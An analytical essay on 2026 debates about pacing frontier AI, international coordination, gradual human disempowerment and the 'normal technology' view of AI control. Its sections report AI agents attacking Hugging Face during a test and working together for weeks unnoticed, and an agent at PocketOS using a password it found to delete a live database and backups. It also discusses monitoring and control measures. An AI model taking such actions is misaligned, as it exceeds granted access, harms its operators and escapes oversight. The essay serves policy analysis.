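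Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, and studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight and believes one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

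Amodei differs most on this point from Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that tests on a weak system can't show what a strong one will do. If they are right, two more years would give researchers a thorough understanding of weaker systems but not of the stronger ones they are worried about. The attack on Hugging Face gives Amodei some support, because it shows that today's models already misbehave in ways that people can study, but it doesn't show that a remedy found on these models would work on much stronger ones.

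Other company heads responded quickly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, endorsed the call. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would leave part of the danger in place, because one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a version OpenAI hadn't released. Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the proposal and said every company had to make sure its own technology was safe, as reported in Boston 25 News' *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*.

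The evaluators have arrived, but Mowshowitz finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies aren't giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a bad sign for the global part of the plan, because a company that is reluctant to open its files to evaluators it invited will be more reluctant to open them to inspectors from a rival country.

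At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and provide for pacing the frontier. He thinks companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they obey the law.

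Amodei continues to oppose a pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. He promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. This is a good question because such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states. If Amodei still said no, his disagreement with MIRI would be about how dangerous AI is and how much good it can do, which even a perfect treaty wouldn't resolve.

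### What they proposed to the Security Council

Amodei, Altman and Bengio addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), Amodei asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify what models can do, and an international system for reporting serious safety incidents.

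These measures would serve different purposes. A ban on using AI for biological weapons restrains people who would misuse AI, so a government could support it while dismissing all worries about autonomous agents. Incident reporting is useful even to a government that thinks the danger is small, much as airlines benefit from hearing about one another's near misses. Common tests address loss of control more directly, and Amodei wanted them to cover both that and misuse. But tests only show what a model did in the test, and someone still has to decide which results should stop a company from going ahead.

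Altman was less specific. He said that governments answerable to their people should shape the most important decisions, rather than laboratories in San Francisco making them alone, which would require cooperation at the international level. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that he reminded the Council that competing countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology". He also didn't want any person, company or country to use the best models to impose a worldview on everyone else, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*.

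Bengio asked for the most, including an agreement among countries that nobody should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to release. Governments would license frontier AI, as they do medicines and nuclear power, and require developers to carry liability insurance. He also called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

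Bengio's proposal could amount to a ban for now. If no developer can currently show that its most capable systems will stay under control, none could get a licence for a system powerful enough to do great harm. MIRI similarly argues that a licensing office would have no test to apply. But MIRI expects the prohibition to last for decades, while Bengio is confident that people can build AI that demonstrably stays under human control, and he is working on it himself. How strict his rule would be in practice depends on how much proof the experts demand.

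The United States told the same meeting that it opposed any global regulatory scheme.

### Whether the companies are trapped in a race

The letter's signers say competitive pressure keeps each company from slowing down alone. Bengio asked the Council not to accept that explanation. He said the race "is not a law of nature" and results from choices the companies make. The companies have said they would slow down if they could. Bengio answered that they can, but added that nobody should count on them to do so.

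Simple arithmetic shows how both could be partly right. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if they move at the same speed, whether fast or slow. If only one races, it earns 15 and the other earns 3. Racing also causes accidents, which cost each company that races 2.

If its rival slows down, a company gets 13 by racing and 10 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 8 by racing and 3 by slowing down. Each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 8, although both would get 10 if they slowed down together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses for the AI companies' situation, and it is what the companies mean by a trap.

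Now suppose a new law makes companies pay for more of the damage, so that racing costs 6. Racing against a slow rival now brings in 9, less than the 10 from slowing down too. Racing against a fast rival brings in 4, still more than the 3 from slowing down alone. Each company would slow down if it were sure the other was doing the same, and evaluators inside both companies could provide that assurance. If racing cost 8, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

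The numbers are invented, but they show that whether companies are trapped depends partly on the rules they work under. Governments can change those rules, and company heads can ask them to. Compulsory liability insurance, which Bengio wants, would make racing more expensive if insurers charged reckless developers more. But a company can't pay for damage greater than everything it and its insurers own, and Amodei agrees that liability isn't enough by itself.

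The companies' actions so far fit Bengio's account better than their own. Axios reported that Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause its model training, so a leading company can stop for a while when it thinks it must. When Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, OpenAI followed. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that good practices spread because companies compete for staff who care about them. He told the Council that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is trapped.

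But these were fairly small concessions. Admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than falling a year behind, and Zuckerberg's response shows that a rival may not follow. Amodei was in an unusually good position to suggest slowing down because his company was ahead at the time, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. A company in third place might find the pressure harder to resist.

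If Bengio is right, one argument for global coordination becomes weaker. Companies and the governments that regulate them can't say that nothing is possible until every country agrees. The United States could require all its own companies to slow down at the same time, so none would lose ground to another American company.

In calling for international agreements, Bengio argues that AI can cause harm across borders. This argument holds whether developers race because they feel forced to or because they want to, since an AI system that escapes control does the same damage abroad either way. If some developers want to race, an agreement would need stronger enforcement, because they will look for ways around a rule that developers who feel trapped would welcome.

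How much one country could delay AI development on its own depends on the size of its lead. MIRI's researchers estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped. If American companies worked at half speed instead, the delay would still total six months, spread over a year, assuming that Chinese companies moved at the old American pace. Amodei wants an extra year or two. By MIRI's estimate, the United States could get about six months of that by regulating its own companies. For the rest, it would need either China's agreement or a longer lead, which Amodei hopes to secure by restricting chip sales.

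## The view that people could lose control gradually, by handing decisions over

Slower development and stricter tests might keep AI systems under control, but they wouldn't stop people from handing decisions over to them. Even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, companies, courts and ministries might delegate one decision after another, each for a good reason, until people had little say in how their own countries worked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) works out this possibility in detail. The argument doesn't require AI systems to rebel or suddenly become much more capable.

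### Why institutions serve people

People steer institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have more influence in a less visible way, because institutions can't function without them. Pay for work has made up about 60% of the American economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies produce what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work.

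Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and Kulveit and colleagues attribute public schooling and wider political rights partly to this need. Even a dictator needs police officers who will carry out his orders. Culture has also depended on people, since a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them.

If AI does the work, governments and cultures depend less on people. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would lose little if its citizens were poor or angry. If AI systems wrote and spread harmful ideas, those ideas could thrive without healthy people to pass them on.

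Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil money, whose governments depend less on their citizens' taxes and can more easily ignore those citizens. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is one, so the comparison has limits. But Norway still needs people to run its ministries, courts and police, and AI could replace many of those workers too.

Competition pushes companies and countries to hand decisions to AI, even if nobody involved wants people to lose influence. A bank that has a person approve every loan is slower than a rival that leaves approvals to AI, so it loses customers and then investors. A country that relies on people for its defence or economic planning may fall behind one that gives AI more power.

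Governments may fail to correct the economy because companies that profit from AI can spend those profits on lobbying. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their standard of living but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, which could lead to human extinction. Much more would have to go wrong for the worse outcome to happen, because governments would have to let people go hungry in a very rich economy. Even the milder outcome would be a serious loss for anyone who cares about self-government.

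### A tax authority that delegates a little more each year

Imagine a tax authority with 1,000 inspectors who each settle 200 disputed returns a year. Of these 200,000 returns, they get 12,000, or 6%, wrong. The authority buys an AI system that gets only 3% wrong.

In the first year, the system makes recommendations and a tax inspector decides each case. By the third year, inspectors see only the cases the system flags as uncertain. In the fifth, the tax authority stops training new inspectors because they would have so little to do. Meanwhile, parliament passes longer and more complicated tax rules because software can apply them easily.

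In the tenth year a baker appeals against her bill. The official who hears the appeal can't follow the calculation, so he checks it with a second AI system, which gives the same answer. A member of parliament asks the minister whether the authority treats small bakeries fairly, and the minister reads out an explanation the system wrote.

The authority now makes half as many mistakes, and each step was reasonable at the time. But if the system misreads the rules for all bakeries in the same way, nobody is in a position to notice, and nobody is clearly to blame. Grey and Segerie (2025) warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that when many people and systems together cause harm, the usual ways of holding someone responsible stop working.

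The minister could order the authority to go back to human decisions. If 50 people still know how to do the work, they can settle 10,000 cases a year, so they would need 20 years to settle one year's disputes. Meanwhile, the country next door would still be answering investors' tax questions within an hour.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh classes this kind of danger as accumulative. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over time until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A decisive catastrophe is a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. She compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

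Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has weakened trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A country might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it so fragile that a modest disturbance could make it collapse.

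This thought experiment illustrates how such a collapse could happen without showing that it is likely. The future that Kulveit and colleagues fear involves no collapse, and in it the tax authority works better than ever. In both accounts, governments would have many chances to step in, unlike in a sudden takeover, but the harm on any given day may look too small to justify doing so.

### Obedient AI in a few hands

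A related fear is that a small group could use AI to seize power. A general who wants to overthrow a government today needs thousands of soldiers to cooperate, and they may refuse. Kulveit and colleagues regard this ability to refuse as one of the main checks on governments. They expect AI to weaken it by automating much of the work of soldiers, police and intelligence officers, and by helping states predict protests and stop them early.

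The danger of a coup grows as engineers get better at making AI obey. A machine that reliably follows its commander's orders won't rebel, but it would also follow orders to carry out a coup. Preventing one therefore requires both technical work on control and rules that settle whose orders the system accepts and make it hard for one person to give them alone.

The AI's owner could be a company as well as a government. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei recalls warning in an essay that AI companies could usurp power.

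### How far delegation has gone

AI companies have delegated much of their own work to AI. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The volume of code per engineer was over 45 times that of 2024. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company's filing doesn't define a contribution or state how much of the code is used without human changes.

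Writing code is also different from deciding what to build. A better measure is the share of AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Claude didn't work entirely without people in any area Anthropic measured.

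In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before it went ahead, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. This is a sensible use of people's time if the software picks the transcripts that most need human review, but people have little chance of finding out if it doesn't.

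Competition appears to drive some of this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing as a claim that it will lose to its rivals unless AI helps to build the next AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic writes that it expects its numbers to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. However, an AI company is an extreme case. Its staff know the tools unusually well, and they can test code by running it, but there is no such test for whether a court judgment is just. The figures show how quickly an organisation can delegate, but they don't show that courts and tax authorities are doing it.

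A person can also sign off on a decision that a machine has effectively made. Psychologists call the tendency to rely on a machine's advice despite having reason to doubt it "automation bias". In flight-simulator experiments in the 1990s, people with an automated aid missed problems that people without one noticed, because the aid hadn't alerted them. Those experiments used simple aids and short tasks, so they can't show how an experienced judge would treat advice from a much better system. The judge would have fewer reasons to overrule that system, but would also get less practice at doing so.

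### Can people take the decisions back?

One objection is that people choose to delegate and can change their minds. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts like those of Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for treating society as passive and including feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process down. People have fought back before. The Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have recently gone on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the weavers were.

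This is a good objection to the idea that everyone would drift quietly into irrelevance, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. Jedlička himself expects serious social conflict and grants that the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so resistance has to come early, when people may see little reason for it. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which automation at first raises wages, which then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

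The history of steam boilers supports both sides. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) recounts that steam-age industrialists argued innovation was too fast for rules, and that boilers went on exploding into the early 1900s. People eventually made boilers safe, but it took decades, and an exploding boiler is much easier to notice than a tax authority that nobody can check.

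Another objection is that earlier automation didn't end democracy. Weaving machines and calculators replaced a great deal of work, and over the same period far more people got the vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that those machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do harder ones, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all mental work better. If they are right, earlier automation is a poor guide to the effects of AI. Their argument is much weaker if a large share of valuable work continues to need people, because the old pattern could well hold.

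Even then, people may not need economic importance to have political power. Pensioners do little paid work and can't strike, but governments court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who would object if someone stopped counting the pensioners' votes. The disagreement is about whether laws and elections can protect people once nobody needs their work. No country has been in that situation, so neither side has direct evidence.

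### The argument among AI leaders in November 2026

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think people will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also cited past remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

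Other AI leaders had already spoken against handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with it. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to decide faster and better than democracies, and that the case against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He accused his critics of confusing AI that governs with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

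Amodei's denial deserves to be taken seriously. He has called for democratic control of AI in essay after essay, and his February remark is consistent with the denial if he meant tasks such as driving. A 2024 passage is harder to reconcile with it. He imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, but he offered this as one possibility and added that human values could guide it. Axios stands by its report, and Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* notes. Those remarks show that he wants to delegate many tasks to AI, but not that he wants it to govern.

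But the distinction between governing and completing a task gives less protection than it seems to. The imaginary tax authority handed over only tasks, yet after ten years no official could check how it applied the law. Altman and Wang face the same problem, since their companies also build systems that take over people's work. Amodei made a similar point when he accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He wants limits on AI that builds its own successors, but his post didn't say where they should be.

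### What a country could do alone

This view supports a narrower case for global coordination than the fear of superintelligence does, because when one country's courts delegate their judgments to AI, other countries can keep human judges.

A country could protect much of its own government cheaply and without a treaty. The tax authority could have inspectors settle 2,000 randomly chosen cases a year without seeing the system's answer. This would take ten of the original 1,000 inspectors, and it would reveal the system's mistakes and preserve the inspectors' skill. Parliament could refuse to pass laws that people can't understand, keep human judges, and require several people to approve any order to an armed AI system.

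A country acting alone would find it hard to protect people's economic importance. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue, limiting what AI systems may own and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. These measures would give up some of the wealth AI could bring, so if only some countries adopt them, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think success depends on international coordination, though they expect even coordinated limits to be mostly stopgaps. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of control.

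The more directly countries compete in an activity, the more they need to coordinate to keep humans in control of it. Courts hardly compete with foreign courts, so a country can keep human judges even if they are slow. Tax authorities compete a little, for investors, and armies compete the most. Amodei said in February that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. A government that thinks this way will insist on human approval for each attack only if it has good reason to believe its enemies do the same.

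## The view that AI is a powerful but controllable technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect most organisations to hand decisions to AI more slowly and carefully than the imaginary tax authority did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that people can and should stay in control of advanced AI, and that this requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough.

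Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything over several decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they later explained that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, still thinks it is the wrong word for a view that allows AI to take over much of human work within a few decades (*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*). The critic has a point, but the argument depends on how fast AI spreads and who decides what AI may do, not on the name.

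### How fast AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish among the invention of a method, the products that companies build with it, and the adoption of those products. In a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models were the invention, code editors with built-in AI were the application, and people who used AI to build simple apps were early adopters. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen, and the economy changes only when people rearrange their work around the products.

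Putting a new technology to use can take a long time. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Progress is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but they took more than two decades because engineers couldn't put thousands of unsafe cars on the road to learn from their crashes.

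If AI agents spread in the same way, people will see them fail at small jobs before trusting them with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

One reply is that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. About 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers cost far more, and that the figures ignore how much people use AI. Their answer is reasonable for the general public but less convincing for a company like Anthropic, where Claude's share of the research grew quickly within a few months.

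*Do humans know when to stop?* (Nageswaran, 2026) summarises a more troubling objection from the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch. AI has to be right nearly all the time to replace workers, but it may be dangerous with only an even chance of succeeding at the software tasks that hacking involves. A hospital would quickly drop an agent that booked half its patients into the wrong clinic, but a criminal could still make a lot of money with an agent that failed in half its attempts to break into hospitals' systems.

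Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt AI. So while slow adoption is a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment, it doesn't protect anyone from cyberattacks.

### Power depends on access

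Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do, from its power, meaning its ability to change the world. A brilliant chess program can't empty a bank account, for example, because nobody has connected it to one. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to acquire power, so they think the outcome depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

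An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, shows how much access matters. An AI agent was working on a routine problem in a test environment when it found a password in an unrelated file. With a single command, it used the password to delete the company's live database and all the backups. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* blames the way people set up the system. Someone had created the password only for managing website domains, but the hosting company gave every such password full powers. The hosting company also kept the backups with the original data and didn't ask for confirmation before deleting them. If the password had worked only for domains, the agent would have got an error message.

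The case also exposes a weakness in the argument, because nobody at PocketOS had decided to let the agent delete the database. An agent that searches for passwords can gain more access than anyone meant to give it, and a more capable agent will be better at finding them.

Competition may also push companies to give their agents too much access. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such races are common and that regulation can end them by making companies pay for the harm they cause. The American steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries went through such a dangerous period. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead, while Cruise took more risks and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

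They admit that social media went differently. It is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed a particular teenager, so companies faced few consequences for neglecting safety, and regulators were slow to act. AI agents will probably cause both obvious harm and harm that is hard to prove. PocketOS knew within minutes what it had lost, but if a bank's agent turns down too many loans, the customers may never find out.

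### Control without perfect goals

Much of the argument about AI safety concerns alignment, which means getting the model's own goals and behaviour right. Narayanan and Kapoor put more faith in control, the measures that people build around a model. Instead of having a person approve every action, which is slow and easily becomes a formality, they borrow from other branches of engineering. An online shop could apply their methods to an agent that looks after its checkout:

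- The agent can change the checkout software but can't open the salary records.
- A separate program stops the agent if it issues more than 50 refunds in an hour.
- Anything it deletes stays in a recycling bin for a month.
- If the agent crashes, the shop goes back to the last version of the checkout that worked.

These measures limit the damage whether the agent has the wrong goal, misunderstands an instruction or obeys a thief. Similarly, boilers have safety valves because their designers can't promise that the pressure will never rise too high.

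MIRI would answer that a system much cleverer than its guards will find a gap that they missed. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will help the guards too, and that engineers have an advantage because they can examine the inside of a model. In 2025 they called deception by AI "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. That was too relaxed, because engineers need time and authority from their employers to solve problems, and in the summer of 2026 one leading AI company had not given its engineers both.

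### What the incidents of summer 2026 changed

Narayanan and Kapoor had expected harm to come mainly from AI in use rather than AI under development, but the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. In September they published a response, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while companies develop and test a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field, such as hacking, while staying mediocre in others.

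They kept the rest of their view. They wrote that OpenAI could have prevented the attack with control methods that already existed, and that the law should make companies liable for what their agents do. Unlike many security experts, they don't think controlling agents is a solved problem. They expect existing methods to be inadequate for more capable agents, so they want more research, better tools and rules that make companies use them. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace if people invest in it, which is a weaker claim than the one they made in 2025.

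*Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026) points out that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months before the hack and failed to act on them. The original argument was that the paperclip robot would be safe because its owners would shut it down as soon as it misbehaved, so this failure damages the argument more than the hack itself does.

Other critics of the more dramatic accounts also blamed people. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour risk building OpenAI's defence. The consciousness researcher Anil Seth objected to a popular blog post that described the agents as a series of secret civilisations. Marcus (2026) reports in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* that Seth still thought the episode showed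 that companies must massively improve how they test and contain AI.

Gary Marcus has doubted for years that language models understand anything. When Anthropic admitted to a lapse, he blamed human error for letting its models roam the internet. But he also thought society had "no idea how to control" the technology (Marcus, in *Three reactions to Anthropics’s latest apologia*). A person can doubt AI's intelligence and still consider it dangerous, because an agent can delete a database without understanding it.

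*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) offers a more hopeful reading of the attack, comparing it to the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of hand and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. Because the worm was an accident, it gave institutions a chance to prepare for people who would do the same on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise find it encouraging that the agents became notorious while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

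In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They place themselves between those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and those who want to shield existing institutions from AI. They think institutions keep society stable but need serious reform.

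They also now take recursive self-improvement more seriously. In 2025 they mentioned it as a possibility but thought a gradual increase in automation was more likely. In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example (AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026)). The new organisation tests whether agents can do open-ended research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the first papers that agents produced. These tests might show when AI can replace researchers, but they could miss an earlier large speed-up, when AI does much of the work and people supervise it, as already happens at Anthropic.

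### Why they prefer resilience to restriction

Governments can try to limit who has access to dangerous AI, for example by licensing developers or forbidding them to publish their models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation, after the treaty on nuclear weapons. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it.

People who hold this view think nonproliferation works badly for AI because nothing in AI is as hard to obtain as enriched uranium. The main techniques are public, and rivals catch up with the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to control which models people may publish, then which research, and its powers would grow with every advance. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, which later made online banking possible, and criminally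 investigated a programmer who had released some.

Restriction could also make society more fragile. If only a few companies may build advanced AI, most hospitals, banks and ministries will depend on the same few models, and one flaw will affect them all. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer outside researchers could study the models. And if a model leaked or training became much cheaper, nobody would have prepared for it, because everyone had relied on the restrictions.

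MIRI's researchers would dispute the comparison with uranium, because their draft agreement treats advanced chips as a similar bottleneck. A strict global ban could probably delay AI by much more than a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against mild restrictions, which delay AI only briefly, and against severe ones, which give governments sweeping powers. It is less convincing to someone who believes the alternative is extinction.

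They do not oppose every restriction, either. They regard American limits on chip exports as modest, though not very effective at keeping dangerous abilities scarce, and they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the RAND research institute, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience on different grounds, as a core part of how a country competes in AI.

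### Defending a hospital

Suppose criminals use AI agents to attack 1,000 hospitals for ransom. At each hospital, the agent has to steal a password, get from the office computers to the clinical ones, lock the patient records and destroy the backups. If it has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step, it will complete all four at about one hospital in 16, or about 63 of the 1,000.

The hospitals could hire security experts who use their own AI agents to attack the systems first and repair the weaknesses they find. The hospitals could also require a physical key as well as a password for staff logins, separate the office network from the clinical one, and keep a copy of the records offline. If these measures halve the agent's chance of success at each step, it succeeds at one hospital in 256, or about four hospitals in total. Those four can still treat patients if the drug pumps have manual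 controls and the staff have practised working on paper.

Real attackers would do better than this example suggests, because they can try again and because one flaw in a popular program can defeat several defences at once. The example still shows why Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience. No single measure has to be perfect, and the same measures help against human criminals, faulty software and agents that escape from a laboratory.

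If a government kept the best hacking models from the public, hospitals would still need defences against similar models soon afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor say freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese model to analyse what was happening because safety limits on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models hampered the work. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that the ability to find security holes also helps people close them.

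Finding security flaws helps only if somebody fixes them, and many hospitals, schools and power companies can't afford security experts. Researchers at George Mason University examined 292 American policy documents on critical infrastructure from 2000 to 2025. They found eight recovery duties for systems that control physical equipment, seven of which only required operators to report a failure to the government (Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* (2026)). Some security measures also created new dangers. Electronic doors that stay locked when they fail will stop a thief, but they have trapped people in fires.

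Narayanan and Kapoor say resilience is neglected because it requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of local organisations to do their jobs well, while a president can restrict a few companies with one order. This explanation weakens their case. If most hospitals won't be ready in time, even a six-month delay is valuable, provided that someone uses it to prepare them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves write that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

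### Failures too large to recover from

Resilience is a good plan for harms that society can survive, but it can't help after extinction or a permanent loss of control. Even a small risk of such an event accumulates, so that a 1% chance each year becomes a 39% chance over 50 years.

In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology*, Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue that society has lost its ability to consistently absorb shocks from new technology, even smaller ones. They also argue that people find destructive uses for a technology sooner than constructive ones, because it is easier to destroy than to build. The early internet partly supports them. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that 15-year-olds were able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. But defences later improved without any government restricting access to computers.

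Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody knows whether catastrophic misalignment is possible. They call it a speculative risk and compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further observations showed which. They want research to settle the question about AI in the same way. But the comparison makes AI look safer than it is, because companies keep building more capable systems while researchers try to find out whether such systems are safe, whereas an asteroid doesn't get bigger while astronomers study it.

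Narayanan and Kapoor's better answer is that dangerous systems will fail visibly before they can do irreparable damage, as they did in the summer of 2026. This contradicts MIRI's premise that people could not correct the first failure. The summer's events support Narayanan and Kapoor only modestly, because OpenAI's agents worked together for weeks before anyone noticed, and nobody can count undiscovered incidents.

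### What they accept and what cooperation they support

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the claim that AI is a threat. They think AI agents could soon make cyberattacks much more common, and they want urgent action on that, as well as defences against biological weapons and military AI. They also worry about job losses, mass surveillance and the concentration of power, which they think people will cause by using AI for their own ends. They don't accept that AI is likely to escape human control permanently, or that governments should make policy as if it were.

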